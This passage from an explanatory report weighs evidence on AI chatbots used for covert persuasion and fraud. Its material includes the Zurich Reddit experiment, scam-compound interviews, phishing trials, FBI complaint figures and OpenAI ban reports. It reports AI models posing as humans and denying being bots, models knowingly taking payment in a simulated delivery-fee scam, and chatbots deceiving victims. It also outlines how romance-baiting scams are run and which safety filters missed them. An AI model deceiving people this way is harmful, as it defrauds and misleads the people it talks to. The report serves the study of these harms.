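The evidence is less clear on whether posing as human makes a chatbot more persuasive. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some people that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an "expert". Both groups were talking with GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the label made no detectable difference, although only 45% of the second group clearly took the expert for a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots persuade people on health topics despite seeming artificial, so posing as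 human may sometimes help.

Suspicion of a motive probably matters more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned some participants that the chatbot was politically biased. Those participants found it less persuasive and were less willing to repeat the exercise. An invented person may therefore be useful to a propagandist mainly because it hides who is paying for the conversation.

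### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic. Outside a survey, the persuader first has to bring up the topic. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. The mentions were so out of place that people noticed at once.

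Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could do this more quietly. They built a ChatGPT-like assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers gave some participants' assistants a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. They chose this policy because few people have firm opinions about it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI.

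Over eight weeks, the hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread). Other users had a single open argument with a chatbot about basic income at the end of the study, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the result by about one point, which could be due to chance, and the open argument would have shifted it by 21 points.

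Part of the reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had encountered it. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never encountered it. Even those who did changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, and those who encountered it more often changed no more than the rest. The passing mentions also made a weak argument, typically totaling 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

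Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would presumably lose more of them. It could also train the model to persuade instead of instructing it to, but Velez and colleagues did not test this.

Elections seldom come up in conversations with an assistant, so it has few chances to persuade voters. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

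A chatbot posing as an invented person on social media has more freedom than an assistant. It has no brand to protect, can raise any subject, and can seek out people who are already arguing.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested chatbot persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite counterarguments, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Over about four months between late 2024 and early 2025, they posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models, from accounts that posed as ordinary users. The characters included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

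The researchers' draft paper reported that these personalised comments earned a delta about 18% of the time and untailored ones 17%, against roughly 3% for human commenters. The small difference between personalised and untailored comments is consistent with the weak effect of personalisation in the *Science* study. According to the draft, no forum user had raised the suspicion that an AI was writing the comments.

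The sixfold advantage over humans is less impressive than it looks, because the human figure includes hasty replies and the researchers did not randomly assign posts to people and chatbots. A delta also shows only what someone is willing to say publicly at that moment. Still, this is rare evidence that chatbots with invented life stories can win arguments with people who don't know they are talking to a chatbot.

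The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and condemned it. None of the users had agreed to take part, the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the accounts had invented suffering to win trust. Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that asking for consent would have spoiled the test. Asking would have spoiled it, but that doesn't justify telling a stranger about a rape that never happened. The university issued a warning, and the researchers gave up their plan to publish, so the results appear only in the draft.

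### Influence operations and the problem of reach

Covert political campaigns have gained less from using AI, at least where anyone has measured the results. In May 2024, OpenAI described five such campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that had used its models to write or translate comments and articles. It rated none of them above two on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for a campaign that stays within a single online community, to six, for one that provokes violence or a change of policy.

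A campaign that Anthropic described in April 2025 came closer to a network of deeper fakes. A commercial service ran more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook and used Claude to decide when each should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their study of debaters that by 2026, political campaigns and covert operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters.

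These reports are a weak guide to the total because AI companies can report only the operations they catch, and contact with a real account doesn't show that its owner changed their mind.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (first circulated in 2025) that the danger lies in coordination. They expect networks of AI personas that remember past exchanges, join online communities, test which messages work and adjust with little human help. A hundred accounts that seem independent could make a fringe opinion look popular without winning any arguments, and people take cues from what others appear to believe.

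Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote the Knight Institute's essay on the "deluge" of generative AI, have long argued that propaganda was already cheap to write before language models existed, and that the hard part is getting it to people it might sway. They examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found that half were not meant to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have cost little to produce without AI.

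Their argument is strongest for articles and images, which still need readers, and weaker for conversation, because a persona can reach some people by replying to them. The Zurich accounts needed no followers, since people had asked for replies. But few places online invite replies from strangers in this way, and platforms can require a phone number or proof of identity before anyone posts.

A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. The average shift in a population is the share of people reached, multiplied by the effect on each person and by the fraction of that effect that lasts. Suppose a network held a full conversation with 1% of voters and moved them by 21 points, as the open argument about basic income did. The vote would shift by 0.21 points. If only 15% of that lasted until election day, roughly what remained in the follow-up to the debating study, the shift would be 0.03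 points. That could decide an extremely close race, but in a country with 150 million voters it would take 1.5 million conversations with willing voters.

This arithmetic leaves out the false consensus that Schroeder and colleagues fear, in which a staged discussion can influence onlookers who never join in. The experiments can't show how large that effect would be, because nearly all of them paired one chatbot with one person.

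## Experiments and interviews on automated fraud

A fraudster has to get people to hand over money, which is a bigger step than changing their opinion in a survey. No ethics board would let researchers take people's money, so experiments on fraud stop at a harmless step, such as clicking a link or installing an app. Interviews with people who have worked in fraud cover some of what the experiments leave out. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) used both methods to study romance-baiting and provides the most direct evidence so far on whether a chatbot could do a scammer's work.

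### Inside the scam compounds

Between 2022 and 2025, the team interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of Southeast Asia's scam compounds, guarded sites where crime syndicates house their workers. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them forced into it by traffickers. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. Charities and survivor networks put the researchers in touch with many of them. For safety, nobody recorded the conversations, so the evidence consists of the interviewers' notes.

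Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the first, workers message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor, doubtful or slow to reply. In the second, they spend weeks or months becoming part of the victim's daily routine. One survivor of this work had played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, a trade the gang chose because most men wouldn't ask about it. In the third, once the victim trusts this invented friend, senior staff take over the chat. They introduce a fake investment platform, let the victim withdraw some early gains and then press for larger sums.

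The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, using insiders' accounts and numbers that its personnel department confirmed. They found that 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, where conversations largely followed scripts and playbooks. The paper's abstract applies this figure to scam labour in general, but one division is not enough evidence for that. Compounds do seem to work in similar ways, since 127 of the 145 insiders described the same handover to senior staff.

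From late 2024, the interviewers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed after that said ChatGPT was part of daily work. Workers used it to polish their messages, translate them and draft replies from a victim's chat history. Managers had told them to avoid Chinese models, for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. Fewer than 35% described early trials of automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. None reported a model running the whole trust-building stage or an entire scam.

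All 34 people agreed, which is good evidence that the practice is common, although they weren't a random sample and some may have known only their own part of a compound. The practice also complicates the idea of a deeper fake. A victim in 2025 might have been chatting with a trafficked worker who pasted in text by ChatGPT, under a name and history that a manager had invented. That chat partner would not have been simply a person or simply a chatbot. In these compounds, AI had mostly helped workers write more fluently, including in languages they didn't speak, rather than replacing them.

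### Seven days with a person and a chatbot

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could replace the workers by having volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two strangers for a week. One stranger was an AI, but the volunteers believed that both were people and that the study was about how relationships form online. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the friendship platonic. The volunteers had to message each for at least 15 minutes a day. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

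The 22 people who finished the week rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human partner. The p-value for the combined trust score was 0.007, so if people trusted both partners equally, a gap this large would appear in about seven experiments out of a thousand. The difference was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. It was weaker, and could more easily be chance, for whether people expected the partner to keep a promise. The app the AI recommended was installed by 46% of participants (about 10 people), and the one the human recommended by 18% (about 4).

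The trust result is more solid than the app result. Every volunteer received both requests, so the test depends on how many people installed only one of the two apps, and which one. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six installed only the AI's app and none installed only the human's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four had installed only the human's app, the split would be seven to one and the probability about 7%, which most researchers would not count as a clear result.

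The two apps also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, each with its own pretext, and some people may have wanted the tool more. Swapping the apps for half of the volunteers would have ruled this out.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, which Gressel and colleagues attribute to lack of time or interest, not to any harm. The dropouts would have met both partners, so excluding them doesn't obviously favour the AI, but it does raise both percentages. Of everyone who enrolled, about 31% installed the AI's app and 13% the human's. These lower figures are relevant because a real scammer would also lose people who lost interest in the conversation.

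The human partners were university employees with six hours' training. Compound workers have months of practice and face violence if they miss a quota, and Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers might do better. The employees also chatted as part of their working day, while the AI answered within minutes and restarted conversations after a silence. The volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive". Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from attention that a busy person couldn't give. A gang would gain the same advantage, since a compound worker has dozens of victims to keep happy, but this wouldn't mean that the chatbot was more charming than a person with enough time.

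The request to install an app carried little risk. According to the instructions to volunteers, both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the request came from someone people had met through a university. A stranger who proposes a cryptocurrency platform has no such backing. The 46% therefore does not estimate the share of people who would hand over their savings.

Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, nevertheless cites these figures as "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators", in a passage that omits the sample size. The experiment better supports the more modest claim that an AI can pose as an invented person for a week with people who aren't expecting an AI. It made some bad mistakes, such as forgetting one volunteer's name and introducing itself a second time, but people accepted an apology for being forgetful.

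### Why 20 of 22 could pick out the AI afterwards

After the week, the researchers told the volunteers that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Random guessing would do this well less than once in ten thousand tries.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias. Once people knew that an AI had been involved, they reinterpreted oddities they had previously excused, much as fraud victims often recognise the warning signs only afterwards. Hindsight makes people feel that they knew all along, but it doesn't help them identify which of two partners was the AI. The volunteers must have had real information, most of it probably from the messages. A simpler reading is that they could identify the AI once they looked for it, but had little reason to do so during the week.

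The question was easy, though, because the volunteers knew that exactly one of their two partners was an AI. The message that revealed the deception also described the AI as "designed to build trust", which may have steered them towards the warmer partner.

Even so, the score contrasts sharply with the results of the five-minute Turing tests in which most judges took GPT-4.5 for the human. The models and personas were different, but a week of messages probably gives more away than a few minutes. Suspicion alone doesn't always protect people, though. One volunteer asked the AI persona whether he was using AI to write his answers. He replied that he was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed him, later writing, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

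A better experiment would warn half of the volunteers on the sixth day that one of their partners might be artificial, then compare how many in each half installed the app. If fewer of the warned volunteers installed it, a well-timed warning from a bank or messaging service might prevent some losses. Otherwise, the volunteers' friendship with the partner would matter more than knowing what to look for.

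### Refusals, warnings and message filters

AI companies generally want their models to disclose that they are AI when a user asks. Gressel and colleagues instructed three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human character, then asked each one 100 times, in ordinary words, whether it was a bot. All three stayed in character every time.

Newer models have replaced those three, and they vary widely in what they will do. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, instructed ten of them to play a seller who offers free garden furniture on a second-hand goods site and asks for the delivery fee in advance. In the real version of this scam, the furniture never arrives. The same model also played the buyer, so no people took part. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%).

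Eight of the ten models played along in almost every conversation. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Meta's Muse Spark stopped selling and warned the buyer in 55. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stayed in character but agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, which protected the buyer without a refusal. In 133 conversations, the model recognised a possible scam and took the money anyway. Squire's title comes from one model's reasoning about whether it was running a scam, which ended with the reassurance that it meant to deliver furniture it didn't have.

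The 61% measures how willing the models were to commit fraud, and is very little evidence of how easily people would fall for it. Squire had told the simulated buyers that they wanted the furniture and would pay once certain conditions were met. Three of the four types of buyer paid in about 90% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the fraud. The fourth, who wanted a way to trace the seller, paid in 21%, and the most willing models persuaded that buyer by inventing a name or phone number.

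The instructions never used the word "scam", and someone could legitimately charge for delivering free furniture. Buyers paid in 85% of the conversations where the seller's readable reasoning showed no suspicion, compared with 48% where the seller had recognised the scam. Better judgement would therefore help, but a model that sees only one conversation often can't know whether the goods exist.

Filters that check each message for harmful content face the same difficulty. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long conversations covering the first two stages of romance-baiting and ran them through filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Meta's filter caught 98% of a comparison set of tax scams, which are full of threats and deadlines. The three filters flagged between 2% and 19% of the romance-baiting conversations, and every flag turned out to be a false alarm. One filter mistook an affectionate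 joke about someone's awkwardness for harassment.

Two of the tools were built mainly to catch abuse, and the messages up to this point in the scam contain none. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block ordinary messages between friends. Gressel and colleagues propose software that follows a whole conversation and looks for a pattern, such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of investments. That might work for a messaging service, which can see the entire exchange. But the company that supplies the model may never see the later messages, because a human takes over before anyone mentions money.

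### Who writes the better phishing email?

Phishing emails impersonate someone trustworthy to get the recipient to click a link or give away a password. Spear phishing emails are tailored to the recipient. A single email tests a chatbot much less than a week of chat does, because the chatbot doesn't have to reply to the recipient. But researchers can send the email to thousands of people and record what they do.

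*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of phishing email on 101 volunteers recruited around universities. The volunteers expected marketing emails, and each received one kind of phishing email, chosen at random. About 12% clicked on a reworked piece of ordinary spam, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI wrote without help, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. The team published the same figures in a journal article, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026).

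Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial on the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*).

| Email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
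| Tailored by a person | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, checked by a person | 56% | not tested |

The AI matched the experts in one trial but did less than half as well as a person in the other. The small groups in the first trial explain part of this difference. With about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%, so either the experts or the AI could have been much more effective than the other.

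The humans also had different tasks. Heiding's experts wrote one email about research positions and sent it to everyone in their group, while the AI looked up each recipient and wrote to them individually. In the German trial, a senior researcher spent seven minutes reading about and writing to each of 100 recipients. The AI in that trial had the same kind of public information, but it used small open models that run on a single graphics card, whereas Heiding's team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. Czybik and colleagues regard their 10% as a minimum because their models were small and the university had warned its staff to expect a phishing exercise.

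The percentages can't be compared directly between trials, because they depend heavily on the story in the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment on 7,225 students in which an average of 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% clicked when the email threatened their course registration. Heiding's volunteers were largely students and researchers, and the experts had offered them research work.

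Czybik and colleagues somewhat overstate the effect of AI tailoring when they conclude that it almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. The AI could tailor emails only to people with some public information online, whereas most recipients of the generic emails had none, and the two groups behaved differently. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Among them, the click rate averaged about 7% for the generic AI email and 5% for the human one. Compared with those rates, tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about one and a half to two.

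More information about the recipient didn't make the AI's emails more effective. People with the most material about them online clicked about half as often as the rest, apparently because the models paraphrased long profiles until few personal details were left. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Engineered Persuasion*, where 180 American workers rated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. Each added level of detail made the emails more convincing by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. Details that fitted the person's routine helped, but wrong or vague ones aroused suspicion. The workers knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so their ratings help to explain the clicks but don't predict them.

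AI has probably caught up with people at writing phishing emails that go to everyone. In the German trial, generic emails by AI and by people did about equally well. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found AI emails as effective as those of communications professionals in a trial on about 9,000 staff of an American university, and more effective when they referred to current events. But the German trial suggests that a skilled person who spends a few minutes on each victim can still beat a cheap model.

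### What a conversation has to earn

If a successful fraud brings in $2,000, a conversation is worth starting only when it costs less than $2,000 multiplied by the chance of success. The fraudster therefore has to succeed more than once in 40 attempts (2.5%) if each conversation costs $50, but only more than once in 2,000 (0.05%) if it costs $1.

A chatbot can be profitable for fraudsters without being a good con artist, as some invented figures show. If a person who costs $50 a conversation succeeds 3% of the time and makes an average profit of $10 per conversation, a chatbot that costs $1 and succeeds 0.5% of the time makes $9, even though it succeeds one-sixth as often. A gang could also run a separate copy of the chatbot for each person it wrote to.

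Heiding and colleagues made a similar calculation for phishing. They assumed that each success would earn $136 and, for lack of anything better, used a marketing figure of 2.35% for the share of clicks that lead to a payment. The experts' emails and the AI's would earn the same, about $1.70 each, because people clicked on them equally often. But the experts' emails took half an hour each, so they would earn about $3.50 an hour, less than the average Russian wage. The AI's took about a minute each and would earn roughly $100 an hour. Building the system would cost a fraudster an estimated $16,120, which would take about 10,000 targets to recover. The calculation ignores the work of turning a click into money, which is nearly all of the work in romance-baiting.

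Skill matters more when each success brings in more money. Victims of romance-baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a success brings in $100,000, the person in the example earns $2,950 a conversation and the chatbot $499. A gang with a limited number of promising victims would keep the person, however cheap the chatbot was. Insiders likewise said that syndicates give the final stage to their most experienced staff, because a mistake would waste weeks of preparation. On this reasoning, full automation should come first to small frauds like the delivery fee and to the early messages that identify likely victims.

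The $50 figure is also wrong for a compound. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. If a syndicate pays its workers little or nothing and has each of them write to dozens of people at once, it may spend very little on each conversation. Replacing the workers with a chatbot would then save hardly anything, and would be worthwhile only if the chatbot were at least about as persuasive.

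That was the position in interviews that ended in 2025, and it may not last. Squire's 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each, with the model playing both sides. They were short, since buyers who paid usually did so by the third turn. The romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues generated lasted a week, with 30 to 50 turns a day. At Squire's price per turn, one of those would cost very roughly a dollar or two, and somewhat more in practice because the model processes a longer history with each reply.

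Besides wages, a compound has to pay for buildings, food, guards and the protection of local officials, and the police can raid it. Gressel and colleagues expect raids and falling prices to push syndicates towards software, which doesn't need housing. They warn that this would not immediately end the use of forced labour, and that thousands of trafficked people are still trapped in the compounds.

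## Crime records, company reports and court cases

Interviews and experiments show how AI can help fraudsters, but not how much money it has helped them take. The best official figures come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people report online crime to the FBI. It counted complaints involving AI for the first time in 2025.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million. They accounted for 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints IC3 received that year and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. The average loss was about $39,900 for AI-related complaints and $20,700 for all complaints.

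Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%. The averages below are the FBI's loss figures divided by its complaint counts.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Average AI-related loss | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,100 | $123,000 |
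| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | $12,800 | $1,100 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 | $1,400 |
| Everything, including types not shown | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $39,900 | $20,700 |

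In business email compromise, a fraudster takes over or imitates a company's email account, usually to redirect a payment. The FBI's tables give no crime type for about 40% of the AI-related complaints. These unclassified complaints account for 11% of the losses.

The $19 million for romance is small given how much of the worry about deeper fakes concerns false lovers, but most romance-baiting cases probably appear under investment. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, and romance-baiting ends in a fake investment. The report's description of cryptocurrency investment fraud, to which Americans reported losing $7.2 billion in 2025, closely matches romance-baiting. The romance category also includes calls from supposed relatives in distress, for which fraudsters may clone a voice. Victims attributed more than $5 million in losses to those calls.

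None of these figures separates chatbots from faked voices, pictures and videos. The FBI's section "How AI Could Be Used in Frauds/Scams" describes videos of celebrities endorsing fake funds and chatbots that produce thousands of different conversations for investment scams, but it covers possible uses and does not give the number of complaints involving each method.

### Why the count could be too low or too high

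A complaint counts as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", but many victims have no reason to mention AI. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam-compound insiders about AI, and all of them said that ChatGPT was part of daily work. The people they targeted would have seen only fluent messages from an attentive stranger.

The FBI also believes it is missing cases, but its argument is weak. It says the gap between AI-related investment losses ($632 million) and all investment losses (more than $8 billion) shows that many victims don't realise AI may be involved. The gap would look the same if most of those frauds had involved no AI. The insiders' accounts are better evidence of undercounting.

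The definition also includes complaints where AI wasn't used to deceive anyone. A fake fund may promise profits from an AI trading program that doesn't exist, and its victims would naturally mention AI when they report it. Other people may suspect a deepfake because they have read about deepfakes. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the report doesn't say that they check whether AI was used.

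Press coverage has tended to leave out this qualification. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as confirmed AI-assisted fraud. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", but that figure would be a minimum only if every mention of AI were correct.

Whether the total is too low also depends on what it is supposed to measure. People probably lost several times $893 million to frauds in which AI played any part. If AI helped in every cryptocurrency investment scam, even just by translating, those scams alone would bring the total to at least $7.2 billion. But the gangs were stealing billions before they had chatbots, and would presumably have stolen much of this money anyway. The amount people lost because of AI could be above or below $893 million, and complaints aren't enough to determine which.

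The FBI's AI figures can't show a trend yet because earlier years had no AI label. If the figures rise in 2026, part of the increase may come from victims who have learned to suspect AI.

### Why AI-related losses are larger on average

The average AI-related loss was nearly twice the overall average, but most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, so it is weak evidence that AI makes fraud more effective. Investment fraud costs far more per victim than most other online crime, and it made up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints.

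If AI made no difference to the size of losses, AI-related investment complaints would average $118,500, the same as other investment complaints, and the remaining AI-related complaints would average $13,100, the same as the rest of the FBI's caseload. Investment complaints make up 19% of AI-related complaints, so the overall AI-related average would be about $33,600. The mix of crimes therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the $20,700 average for all complaints and the $39,900 average for AI-related ones.

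The rest need not be an effect of AI. Someone who has lost $150,000 may write a longer complaint, or may have talked to a bank investigator first, and so be more likely to mention AI. Phishing shows how strong this selection can be. Most people who report a phishing message have probably lost nothing, which would explain the $1,100 average, but those who mention AI in their complaints may more often have lost money. A few very large losses can also distort an average, especially for business email compromise, which had only 135 AI-related complaints.

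In romance and tech support fraud, where success depends heavily on keeping a conversation going, the average AI-related loss was about a quarter lower than usual. This is another reason not to treat the higher overall average as evidence of better deception. It doesn't show that chatbots are worse at these frauds, because the same selection problems apply.

Records from a scam compound could support a fairer comparison, if police seized them and the gang had kept track of which workers used a chatbot and what each victim paid.

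### What OpenAI saw in the accounts it banned

The company that runs a chatbot can see what a fraudster types into it, which victims can't. OpenAI has published several reports on accounts it banned for fraud.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers gangs that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation, and the company concluded that they were mainly fitting AI into methods they already used. But some workers pasted in a target's message and asked ChatGPT to reply as an invented investment expert. Others told it to remove long dashes, probably because readers associated them with AI.

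One gang invited people to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen accounts discussed investments. One account posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying experience and confidence. The scammers had translated the entire discussion from Chinese in a single block, so newcomers who thought they had joined a lively group of traders were reading a script. This resembles the staged consensus that researchers fear in politics, but with six accounts instead of thousands.

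OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the most automated case, which the company named "Date Bait". Scammers, very likely in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating and escort service, and paid to show them to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Anyone who clicked reached a chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. It offered a choice of women and types of relationship, then sent the man to Telegram with a promotional code.

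On Telegram, automated replies alternated with human operators who used ChatGPT, and the messages became more romantic and sexual. The receptionist then passed the man to a "mentor", who pressed him to pay for a series of "missions", such as supporting a chosen woman in a competition. The mentor also used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. Meanwhile, the staff estimated how much more each man could pay, which they called the "kill" value. They invented a final fee to collect that amount, then blocked him. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, roughly $1,200, although the report converts it to $12,000.

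The receptionist is the closest thing to a working deeper fake in these reports. It worked at the start of the scam, and human scammers became more involved as the sums grew, which fits the economics of fraud. But OpenAI doesn't say how many men thought the receptionist was human, and it attributes much of the response to the targeted advertisements. From the scams it has examined, OpenAI judges that how a gang reaches people matters a great deal, regardless of how much AI the gang uses.

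In another case, scammers posing as lawyers approached fraud victims and offered to recover their money for a fee. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to forge bar association cards. A website connected to the scheme imitated the FBI's complaint centre, and its "file a complaint" button led to an impostor's Telegram account. A victim who used it would have reported the original fraud to the scammers, and might never have appeared in the FBI's statistics.

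OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network probably based in Poipet, a Cambodian border city long associated with scam compounds. The report concerns accounts that OpenAI banned earlier that year after a lead from WhatsApp. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and its members posed as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to help create false identities, to write and translate messages, and to make images of passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen.

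People still did much of the work. The network advertised "chatter" jobs that came with flights, meals and accommodation, and its managers used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. The recruitment suggests that in early 2026 this network, at least, still found human labour worth paying for or coercing, since a gang that had replaced its chatters with software would not need to recruit more.

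OpenAI could not determine how much money the network took or which workers were there against their will. The scammers' messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets, and some described individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. It sees a target's reply only if somebody pastes it into ChatGPT or connects the chatbot directly to the conversation, and it doesn't see what a gang does with another company's model. The February report says that the Date Bait gang was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but that too rests mainly on what the scammers wrote, and workers reporting to their bosses have a reason to make their results look good.

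These reports are therefore good evidence of how gangs use a chatbot, though a poor guide to how much the gangs earn from it. They also leave out fraudsters OpenAI didn't notice, including those who run open models on their own computers.

In the October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. The estimate compares numbers of uses, not amounts of money, and a scammer can send one translated message to thousands of people, while someone who checks a suspicious text protects only one. OpenAI also has an interest in the comparison and doesn't explain in the report how it made the estimate, though the figure is still a useful reminder that potential victims have chatbots too.

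### Three impersonations of real people

The best-known cases involve impersonation of particular executives and officials. They differ in how much the deception relied on text, voice, video or ordinary human effort.

| | Arup, 2024 | Marco Rubio, 2025 | New York indictment, 2026 (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Message from a false finance chief | Messages on Signal | Email from a false chief executive |
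| Voice | Faked voices in a video meeting | AI-generated voicemails | AI imitation of the chief executive on calls |
| Video | Recorded fakes of several colleagues | None reported | Chief executive's image on some calls |
| Human work | Preparing the meeting and directing the transfers | Choosing and contacting the targets | Playing the lawyer and moving the money |
| Outcome | About $25 million lost | No known success | About $129 million stolen |

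In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video meeting where the finance chief and several colleagues seemed to be present, and afterwards made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else in the meeting was fake, and the fraudsters had prepared the recordings in advance from existing footage. The fake colleagues gave instructions but didn't really converse. This was an ordinary deepfake, and it worked partly because employees don't usually question their finance chief closely.

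In a cable that became public in July 2025, the US State Department warned that someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal had contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The impostor, who used no video, left AI-generated voicemails for at least two of them and sent another a text message inviting them to talk on Signal. Officials described the attempts as unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. A voicemail can't answer questions, so someone would have had to handle any reply. It isn't publicly known whether a language model wrote the texts. The FBI had warned in May about a campaign of messages impersonating senior officials, and it repeated the warning in December. Such impostors may want information or access to accounts, so even a successful attempt might not show up as a financial loss.

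The largest sum appears in an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, which federal prosecutors in New York unsealed on 5 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people, but the technology in this case was much more modest. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarises the allegations.

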